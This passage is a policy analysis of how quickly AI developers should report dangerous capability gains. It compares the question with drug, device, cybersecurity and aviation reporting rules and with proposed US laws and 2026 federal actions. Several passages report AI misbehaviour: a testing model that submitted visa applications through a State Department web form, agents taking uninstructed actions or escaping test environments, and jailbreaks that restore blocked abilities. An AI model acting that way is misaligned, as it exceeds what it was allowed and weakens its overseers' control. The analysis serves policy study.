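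The rule also covers distributors and others whose names appear on the label. They can pass a report to the manufacturer within five calendar days instead of sending it to the FDA. The manufacturer then has 15 days, so the report may take 20 days to reach the FDA. A company that builds scaffolds around someone else's model could pass on its test results in the same way, with a similar delay.

*Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths* (Andrews, 2015) describes a study of more than 1.6 million reports from 2004 to 2014. Drug companies sent about 90% of them on time. Roughly 12% of reports about deaths were late, compared with 9% of other reports. The researchers could see no practical reason for delays of several months, since companies only have to forward the raw information.

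The real record may be worse, because the researchers had to rely on dates and classifications that the companies supplied. A company can escape the deadline by classifying a case as not serious or by misstating when it first heard of it. Andrews notes that the FDA had sent letters complaining of both practices. An AI developer could do much the same by calling a capability immaterial, or by treating the date of the 29 July committee meeting as the day it found out.

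Medical device makers normally have 30 days to report a problem to the FDA after learning of it. Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late* summarises a study of more than 4.4 million device reports from 2019 to 2022. Manufacturers filed 13.6% of them late, and more than two thirds of the late reports arrived over six months after the manufacturer knew of the problem. Many other reports had missing or invalid dates, so nobody can tell whether they were late.

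The same figures give some idea of how many reports a broad duty can produce. About 2.87 million of the reports concerned malfunctions and 13,587 concerned deaths, a ratio of more than 200 to 1. The malfunction reports may still have been useful, since a minor fault may warn of a fatal one, but an agency needs a good way to find the urgent reports among them.

Earlier reports can help a regulator notice a danger much sooner. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* recalculated when statistical tests would have raised an alarm if every report had reached the FDA 15 days after the patient fell ill. For a muscle disorder linked to the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, two of the three tests would have raised the alarm within about a month of the drug's release instead of after five to seven months. The result overstates what a legal deadline could achieve, because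 part of the real delay came before any company had heard about the patient. A duty to report a capability gain has the same limit, since it can't start before somebody tells the developer about the gain.

### Staged deadlines in cybersecurity

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report in stages. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer has 24 hours from becoming aware of an exploited flaw or a severe security incident to send an early warning, and 72 hours to send a full notification. These reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market, although most of the Act does not apply until December 2027.

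The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the company's 72-hour notification, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The incident deadline is useful because officials know exactly when they received the notification, so the company can't dispute when the month began.

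It is too early to know how well the system works. Markovic (2026) reported in mid-September, in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, that the website was running, so there is less than three months of experience with it.

The Act is also a better precedent for how quickly to report than for reporting a capability before anyone misuses it. It requires reports on flaws that a malicious actor is known to be exploiting, so a manufacturer that finds a dangerous flaw before any attacker does not have to report it under this provision. The Act will also mostly not cover hosted AI models because, as Orrick explains, it does not normally apply to software that users only reach remotely.

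The American equivalent for critical infrastructure is not in force. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024. CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline to finish the rule. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on 10 November that the White House had been reviewing the final version since 1 October. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

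Once the CIRCIA rule takes effect, companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident after they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment after making it. A payment is a good starting point for a clock because the company's accounts show when it happened. Many of the comments on the 2024 proposal asked for a narrower scope, less work and a closer match with other federal rules. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes meetings in June 2026 at which CISA was still collecting views. Because the rule was not yet in force, CIRCIA provides no evidence yet about how companies behave under a 72-hour deadline, but it does suggest that a broad reporting duty can take years to take effect.

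### Reports in stages

The best-supported design is a short provisional notice followed by a fuller report. The provisional notice could be due 72 hours after the first score that meets the trigger, unless the testers have found an error by then. In the July example, the deadline would be 4 July. The notice would give the model's old and new scores, the number of attempts and the token budget. It would also state whether outsiders have the method and which checks remain.

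The full report could be due 15 days after the provisional notice, on 19 July. By then the developer would have repeated the test and tried other networks. Like the EU's one-month period for severe incidents, the 15 days would start on a date the recipient already knows. A final report could follow within two weeks of new safeguards taking effect, because the developer can then say whether they work.

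Under this design, the developer would send its first notice 25 days before the safety committee's finding on 29 July. OpenAI disclosed its concerns about Astra 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion, so a large developer can evidently give notice that early. However, Astra had not been released. The concerns also later proved correct, so the case doesn't show what happens to a company whose early warning is wrong.

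A deadline that starts when a model reaches a certain test score can't cover every discovery. Anthropic's researcher found the attack on HAWK during a research project, with no test score to start the deadline. For discoveries like that, the 72 hours would have to run from a reasonable belief that the capability is dangerous, which would lead to disputes about whose belief counts.

#### Shorter clocks for graver cases

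Several laws set shorter deadlines for more urgent dangers. For example, the eCFR's *Other postmarketing reports* gives American drug companies three working days to report a contaminated batch that has already left the factory. Officials may need to get that batch off the shelves quickly.

For AI, delay is most dangerous when attackers can already use the new method and nobody can block them. If a working scaffold for network attacks is public and works with a model whose weights anyone can download, 24 hours seems reasonable for a provisional notice. Under the simple model, the developer would report immediately in such a case. If the only copy of the scaffold is on the developer's own servers, there is much less reason to hurry, and a week would be enough.

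The longer deadline should depend on facts that outsiders can check, such as whether the method is public and whether people can download the weights. These are better tests than how serious the risk is, because the drug companies' record shows what can happen when a firm gains time by choosing the milder category. If the facts change, the developer should have to move to the shorter deadline. For example, if somebody leaks the private scaffold on 3 July, the notice would be due on 4 July instead of 8 July.

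#### Correcting and withdrawing a report

If a quarter of provisional notices are false, as in two rows of the model, officials need to find out quickly which ones. The FRONTIER Act would allow but not require a developer to amend an incident report "as necessary". The AI Incident Reporting Act would accept reports with incomplete facts but sets no time limit for supplementing them. The drug rule is stricter, requiring companies to investigate every urgent case promptly and send new information within 15 days of receiving it. If they can't get more information, they should keep a record of their attempts.

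A capability rule could require a developer to correct a notice within 72 hours of learning that it materially overstated or understated the model's capability. For example, a model that scored 60% in the first test might score 30% or 85% in the larger one. If the whole result came from a broken test, the developer would withdraw the notice and explain the error. The correction should go to everyone who received the original notice, since an agency that acted on it may otherwise keep doing so.

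Most of the harm from a false alarm comes after the notice arrives, as people spend time and money responding to it. If the developer can withdraw the notice within days, F is smaller, and the best deadline for the first notice is shorter.

### Objections to short deadlines

Developers can reasonably object that a short deadline takes time from the few employees who understand a surprising test result, because the same people should be checking it and improving the safeguards. A Council of the EU document on reporting by banks and other financial firms addresses this problem by limiting what the first notice must contain. The provisional notice described above would contain half a dozen facts that the testers already have. The objection would become valid again if an agency added a questionnaire like the one Commerce planned in 2024.

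Overlapping rules are harder to solve. A developer could face different deadlines in California, New York and Europe for the same event, each with its own form. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the CIRCIA rule fit existing ones. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers need to tie reporting to its public purposes if they want to harmonise it. That approach is useful here because a notice meant to warn defenders needs to be fast and can be short, while information meant to help officials understand long-term trends can wait for a periodic report.

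The fear of premature alarm is harder to answer. A mistaken notice might leak and damage a company's reputation, or lead a government to restrict a model that was no more dangerous than before. Developers have reason to take the risk of restriction seriously, since a government order forced Anthropic to shut off two models in June 2026. Marking a notice as provisional helps, and a clause like the one in the drug rule could make clear that reporting is not an admission. But neither prevents officials from overreacting, and a company that expects them to will look for reasons not to report.

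Short deadlines could also discourage testing. If a surprising score starts a 72-hour clock, a manager may prefer not to run the test, or ask staff to try new scaffolds informally and write nothing down. Starting the clock later would weaken this incentive, but it would also let companies delay by leaving results unexamined. It would be better to require some regular tests with up-to-date scaffolds and token budgets, so that a developer can't avoid the deadline by not looking for new capabilities. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) quotes an editorial, published with the medical device study, that reaches a similar conclusion about relying on manufacturers' reports and calls for regulators to look for problems themselves in data from routine care.

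## Who receives the report and what follows

A quick notice is useful only if somebody can act on it. In the July example, the developer would tell the government about the jump from 10% to 60% by 4 July. The hospitals and water companies that attackers might target would still not know about it, and the official who reads the notice may have no authority over them or over the model.

### From finder to defender

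*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for reporting dual-use capabilities, which other writers call dangerous capabilities. A finder, such as a developer or an independent researcher, reports the capability to a coordinator, a single office that collects reports and decides which ones deserve attention. The coordinator passes those to defenders, who can do something about the danger.

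Most of the defenders would be government agencies, organised into working groups, each with a lead agency. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to choose the coordinator, and Congress or the president to choose the lead agencies. They argued that nobody at the time was clearly responsible for some risks, such as models deceiving people or acting on their own. AI companies and the firms that rent out computing power would also take part, because they can cut off access.

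Suppose a customer built the July scaffold and emails the developer about it. The developer repeats the test and notifies the coordinator. The coordinator concludes that the result is real and serious and sends it to the working group for cyberattacks. The group warns the operators of important networks while the developer restricts access to the model. Ideally all this happens before the scaffold becomes public, since the system exists to give defenders as much time as possible.

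The proposal works through two examples. In one, somebody improves an open-source biological design tool after its release, and it becomes noticeably better at designing pathogens. Governments then track progress in the field and gradually develop countermeasures. In the other, a developer finds a hacking ability in a model before release, and the government and AI developers use it to protect critical infrastructure.

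*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed a faster and more forceful system. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", much like the safety case in the EU's Code. Any event that weakened a claim in it would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment and demand information about the cause. The July jump would count as an incident if the developer had claimed in January that the model was poor at network attacks.

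Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* defends this definition as a compromise between missing threats and raising unnecessary alarms. It adds that a complicated definition takes time to apply, because staff must work out whether it covers the situation while the attackers continue. But "weakens" is a much lower threshold than the EU Code's "materially undermined", and a developer with a detailed case might find that something weakens one of its claims every week.

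### Why a capability is unlike a software flaw

O'Brien and colleagues loosely modelled their system on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Under that practice, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, gives the maker time to fix it, and only then makes the flaw public. The wait makes sense because the maker can normally remove the flaw.

A developer often can't remove a dangerous capability. The skill a model uses to break into a network is largely the same skill it uses to find security flaws in a customer's own network, so training it away would ruin the model for defenders. The developer can add filters or train the model to refuse some requests, but a jailbreak may make the ability available again. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't change their copies.

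A faulty program and a model that becomes dangerous also differ in who has to act. The program's maker is the obvious party to notify and can also repair the fault. When a model becomes good at attacking networks, thousands of network operators may need to act, and most of them have never dealt with the model's developer.

Publishing a scaffold is also more dangerous than publishing a software flaw. The details of a flaw do little harm once most users have installed a patch, but a scaffold stays useful to attackers as long as there are unprotected targets, and it may also work with a rival's model.

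The attack on HAWK, the experimental signature scheme, involved both kinds of disclosure. Telling HAWK's designers about the attack was ordinary vulnerability disclosure, because they could respond to it. The discovery that a model could find such an attack mattered to everyone who relies on cryptography, and no single group could fix the problem. Anthropic also gave US officials an advance copy, which was closer to a capability notification.

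The comparison with software works best for hacking. The model's capability can't be fixed, but defenders can run the same model on their own systems and patch the flaws it finds. In biology, a new vaccine or a better screening system takes far longer to develop than a software patch.

### Finders outside the developer

An outsider who discovers how to make a released model much more dangerous has few good ways to disclose it. The outsider may have broken the developer's terms of service and could lose access by admitting it. The developer may dismiss the report or treat it as an ordinary complaint. Publishing the method is easy and brings credit, but it also helps attackers.

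O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers set up clear procedures for receiving reports from independent researchers, based on the policies many companies already have for software flaws. They found that several disincentives keep all kinds of finders from reporting to the government.

The bills in Congress would do little for outsiders. The AI Incident Reporting Act, the House bill with the seven-day deadline, would protect only developers that submit reports, so a customer who sent the Commerce Department the same information would have no protection. The FRONTIER Act, the other House bill, would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, but officials would have to review only the reports from developers. A jump in a test score isn't a critical safety incident, so a researcher who found such a jump would have no right to report it this way.

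A better channel would come with a promise not to punish people for testing in good faith, and would let them go to the coordinator if the developer didn't reply within a few days. The first report should include only the scores and a general description, because a working attack scaffold shouldn't be sent to an inbox that dozens of people can open.

### The federal arrangements of autumn 2026

The federal government demanded faster reports in October 2026, after an incident at Anthropic. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report on the incident. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its testing models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public web form in August and one in May. Officials processed none of them, and nobody found any damage to the department's systems.

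The notice came at least 38 days after the August applications and at least 130 days after the May application. A legal deadline would normally run from the day Anthropic noticed the applications, which may have been much later.

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the episode prompted the first "action" by the White House task force on AI, called the Super Intelligence Force. The task force described disclosing and fixing security incidents as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalties for companies that fail to do so.

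Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the task force's leaders as warning that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. The task force formally adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which gave it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to a White House account, the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The demand for prompt notification and adequate correction therefore seems to rest on political pressure. That may be enough for a company that wants the government's goodwill, but a company that ignored the demand would be hard to fine.

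Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, has the job of building the reporting system, which is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues. Including jailbreaks is useful because the state laws mostly don't require reports of them. "Other issues" could include a new capability, but a company with a surprising test result can't tell from that phrase whether it has to report it.

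#### The voluntary practices

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. NIST is the federal standards agency, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA protects civilian networks. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments where companies test models.

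One of the document's ten practices is to notify the government, but the document is about "control incidents" and near misses. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's limits. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

The jump to 60% is neither. The tester told the model to attack the simulated network, so the model did what its operator wanted. If criminals told the model to attack a real network, that wouldn't be a control incident either, because the definition excludes actions that an adversary directs. It would be a control incident if the model broke out of the simulation on its own and attacked something else.

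A capability rule could still borrow parts of these practices. Companies should agree in advance on how to score severity, rehearse their response, and give affected outsiders a way to report incidents. A company that had done this would find it much easier to send a capability notification within 72 hours.

Other governments have also focused on incidents. At a closed meeting in Singapore in October, they asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report faster when people use AI in cyberattacks, according to *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026).

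Part of the trouble may be that a capability notification falls between two established categories. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments for collective learning, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. News of a new capability is the kind of knowledge people usually share informally, but it may need the speed and fixed recipient of an incident report.

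More than 400 people attended that workshop in May 2026. NIST's summary of the findings, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists incident information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as matters for future work.

#### Who would warn the defenders

The United States has parts of the system that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, but they are spread across agencies. Michael is building the channel for developers' reports at the Defense Department, while both House bills would send reports to the Commerce Department. CISA, which works with the operators of critical infrastructure, is not on the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts say the group could stumble in working with those operators without CISA.

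A warning about the July scaffold might also reach providers of essential services through a group that the White House announced in July. The group brings them together with AI developers to share information about security flaws, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). This would work only if whoever received the developer's notice passed it on, and neither House bill requires Commerce to do that. The AI Incident Reporting Act says only that Commerce "may" share reports with other agencies, and doesn't mention companies.

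### What the recipients can do

The mildest response is to limit how people use the model. If a larger token budget caused the gain, capping the budget can reverse much of it. In AISI's illustration, capping each task at 10 million tokens instead of 50 million would lower the success rate from 30% to about 17%. An attacker could try to continue a task in a new session or open more accounts, so the developer would have to watch for both.

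If the gain came from a feature, such as a tool or a fine-tuning service, the developer can switch that feature off or offer it only to customers whose identity it has checked. A scaffold built by an outsider is harder to restrict. The developer can block requests that resemble the scaffold's, but whoever runs the scaffold can change the requests so that they no longer match.

Warning defenders works even when nobody controls the model, but it is slow, and some operators can't do much with a warning. A large bank can patch its systems over a weekend, while a small water company may have one technician and equipment that nobody has updated for ten years.

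| Response | Model offered as a service | Open-weight model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap tokens or requests | Reverses part of a gain from larger budgets | No effect on downloaded copies | Legitimate long tasks also fail |
| Restrict a feature or group of users | Works if the gain depends on that feature or group | No effect on downloaded copies | Attackers may pass the checks |
| Warn defenders | Useful | Useful, and often the only option | Slow; the warning may leak |
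| Withdraw the model | Stops nearly all use | Stops new downloads from the developer only | Defenders lose the model too |

Withdrawal makes most sense when the danger is immediate and a milder measure wouldn't contain it. It is also the response developers fear most, so it is the most likely to make them hesitate to report.

### The June withdrawal

The US government has already forced a developer to withdraw AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone and restored them on 1 July.

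The order concerned only foreigners, but Americans lost access as well. A company that can't quickly establish which of its customers are foreign may have to cut off everyone to comply. If the danger lay in a particular feature, a restriction on that feature would have been easier to apply to the right people.

Commerce also acted quickly, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, a developer that discovered a dangerous capability on launch day would have until 16 June to report it. The 72-hour provisional notice described earlier would have been due on 12 June, the day Commerce acted. Officials who act within three days will often have to do so before they receive a proper report from the developer, and must rely on whoever reached them first.

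How long a withdrawal should last depends on the reason for it. If people have found a way past the safeguards, the developer can repair them, show that they work, and restore the model. If the model is more capable than anyone thought, better safeguards reduce the danger, but the higher capability remains. If a withdrawal order doesn't state the reason, the developer has to guess what to fix, and other developers have to guess whether their models have the same problem.

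People also dispute what kind of power the government was using. An executive order that same month had called for a voluntary framework on access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), calls the result a licensing system in practice. A developer that needs the government's tolerance to keep a model on sale has a reason to stay on good terms with officials, which could encourage early reports, but it also has a reason not to give them evidence that would support an order against it.

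### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would explicitly allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, or the model's release or internal use. The Secretary would first have to find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. The order could apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access, or only while specified safeguards are missing. That would allow most of the milder responses in the table.

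The first stage, a provisional order, would need only a preliminary determination and would last at most 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger were too imminent. The second stage, a final order, would require a written finding with its factual basis. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding for each renewal. Violations would carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order would face up to ten years in prison.

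Had the bill been in force in June, it would not necessarily have brought the models back sooner. If the Secretary had issued a provisional order without notice on 12 June, Congress would have received a copy by 15 June, and Anthropic could have requested a hearing until 22 June. The Secretary would have had 30 days from receiving the request to decide, so a request made on the last day could have gone unanswered until 22 July, three weeks after the models actually returned. In the meantime, the courts could have reviewed the order only on constitutional grounds. The order could have remained in force until 27 July.

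The Secretary wouldn't have had to publish the order either, because the duty to publish covers final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind an order. If the Secretary had rescinded it on 1 July, the public would have seen the reasons, with redactions, but the Secretary could have let it expire without publishing anything. A short suspension could therefore remain about as opaque as before, although the developer would get the evidence for it at the hearing.

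The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to stop an action that broke this rule. The rule might not prevent a repeat of the events of June, because whether it applies depends on the government's stated reason. Officials who restrict foreigners' access to keep a technology away from rival countries could argue that they are acting on different grounds.

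#### From a verifier's report to an order

A capability gain could lead fairly directly to an emergency order. In the earlier example, an independent verifier decides on 10 July that the developer's safeguards are no longer adequate. If the verifier also thinks the danger is an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, by 13 July. Its full report is due by 17 July.

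The process takes longer if there is no emergency. The developer would have seven days to tell the verifier what it plans to do, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the plan is enough. Both the plan and the verifier's judgment must reach Commerce within 21 days of the verifier's report, so by 7 August. That is 37 days after the discovery, and the bill doesn't require Commerce to warn anyone during that time.

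An order can do little about an open-weight model. The order would cover modified versions, including fine-tuned ones, and would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. It would probably not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights a year ago and works alone.

### Whether a duty to report discourages testing

Developers have to report only what they discover, so a duty to report may make them look less hard for dangerous gains. In an example with invented numbers, a test costs $0.4 million and has a 5% chance of revealing a dangerous gain. Learning about the gain early is worth $20 million to the developer, because it can strengthen its safeguards in time. Without a duty to report, the test is worth $1 million on average, which is more than it costs, so the developer runs it.

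Now suppose that each report costs the developer $15 million in lost sales, legal fees and bad publicity. A discovery is then worth only $5 million to the developer, and the test is worth only $0.25 million, less than the test costs. With these numbers, a developer that thinks only about money would stop testing once a report cost more than $12 million.

Lawmakers can encourage testing by making reports cheaper or by penalizing developers that skip the test. If legal protections cut the cost of a report to $10 million, the test is worth $0.5 million to the developer, which runs it again. If a report still costs $15 million, the developer saves $0.15 million by skipping the test. A $2 million fine for skipping it, with a 10% chance of being caught, costs the developer $0.2 million on average, which is just enough to make it run the test.

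The objection is weaker in practice than this suggests, because developers also test models to improve them, to reassure customers and to comply with European rules. It is probably most serious for old models, because a company has little commercial reason to pay to draw out the hidden abilities of a model it is about to replace.

#### Limits on using a report against the reporter

The AI Incident Reporting Act is meant to reduce the legal risk of submitting a report. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that submitted it, or obtain it through discovery, in which parties to a lawsuit demand each other's documents. The same protection would cover material the developer created solely to prepare the report. Federal, state and local governments couldn't use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action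 against it. The reports would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

Under the bill's exceptions, a government could still use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety, so it could presumably rely on the report to restrict or withdraw the model. The bill therefore protects a developer from some of the legal consequences of reporting, but not from lost sales, which are the largest cost. The exception is right, since a report that nobody could act on would be pointless.

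Courts could also hold the developer liable based on independently obtained evidence. The original test logs exist whether or not the developer sends a report, so the protection for material created solely for the report probably doesn't cover them. A cautious lawyer might therefore still advise against running the test.

The FRONTIER Act keeps reports confidential but does not similarly limit their use against the developer. It does give developers a chance to fix a problem before an order takes effect, which may matter more to them than immunity in court. A future law could also promise that if a developer reports promptly, officials will first try the least disruptive response that is adequate.

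#### Aviation and cybersecurity

American pilots and others have long been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to a confidential system run by NASA, which doesn't discipline pilots. Section 91.25 of the federal aviation rules bars the Federal Aviation Administration from using those reports in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. An AI law could also separate the recipient from the enforcer by sending reports to a coordinator that has no power to impose fines or suspensions.

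However, pilots who flew at the wrong height already know it, and the promise only has to persuade them to admit it. A developer must first decide to pay for a test. The aviation system is therefore evidence that limits on use get people to report what they know, but much weaker evidence that such limits would keep developers testing.

Cybersecurity officials seem to share the worry about legal risk. In November, Trump's AI task force discussed how to encourage infrastructure companies to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The timing is awkward because the American law that supports sharing cybersecurity information is due to expire in December, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. These discussions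 show what officials believe, but not how many reports the fear of lawsuits has prevented.

#### Required tests, verifiers and whistleblowers

Limits on use can't help if nobody tests the models. Unlike the EU's Code, the AI Incident Reporting Act doesn't require developers to test, so a developer that never examines its old models wouldn't know about their new capabilities and would have no duty to report them.

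The FRONTIER Act relies partly on verifiers, who have different incentives from developers. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to find and report problems. But developers choose their own verifiers, and a verifier with a reputation for alarming reports may find it hard to get work. Commerce could also order an extra assessment at any time to monitor a significant change in risk.

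Employees can reveal a result that their company has hidden. The AI Incident Reporting Act does not protect them if they do, and the FRONTIER Act gives them only the confidential channel that the public can use to report incidents, without banning retaliation. Better protection would make it riskier for a manager to hide the 60% result. It would do less to deter a manager from cancelling the test, because an employee could then report only a suspicion.

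### Leaks and overload

A detailed report on a dangerous capability may help an attacker, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the report, the risk of a leak is about 1% with ten recipients and 63% with a thousand. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have Commerce inform ten congressional leaders within 48 hours of any report that involves an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and their staff would probably see it too.

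Recipients don't all need the same information. The coordinator needs the scores and enough detail to judge them, and a few government testers may need the scaffold itself to repeat the result. A water company needs to know which of its systems are exposed and what to do about them. If a warning that omits the method leaks, attackers learn that a method exists, which is useful to them but much less useful than a working tool.

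A leak could also harm the developer, especially if the result later turns out to be wrong. The FRONTIER Act would restrict incident reports to people with a specific need to see them. It would also let state attorneys general choose to receive copies, so as many as fifty more offices could have them.

Too many reports can be as harmful as too few. O'Brien and colleagues interviewed experts, who widely agreed that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. O'Brien and colleagues warned that this vagueness might lead companies to report too much, to avoid liability for staying silent, which could inundate the coordinator and the defenders. They cited the troubles of the CyberTipline, the American hotline for reports of online child sexual abuse material. Vagueness can also lead companies to report too little, if they fear that the law's protections won't cover a particular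 report.

The earlier example of expert judgement, in which a company sent about 13 notices a year, or 43 if it feared penalties, gives a rough idea of the workload. With 15 such companies, the coordinator would receive about 195 or 645 notices a year. If each notice took three working days and an analyst worked 220 days a year, it would need about three analysts or nine. A national government could afford either team, but people who can judge a test of hacking or virology are scarce, and developers pay them much more than governments do.

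O'Brien and colleagues suggested developing a common language for sorting reports, perhaps modelled on a system CISA uses to rank software flaws by how urgently someone must act. For capability gains, the coordinator could rank notices by the same facts that would set the deadline, such as whether the method is public and whether people can download the weights.
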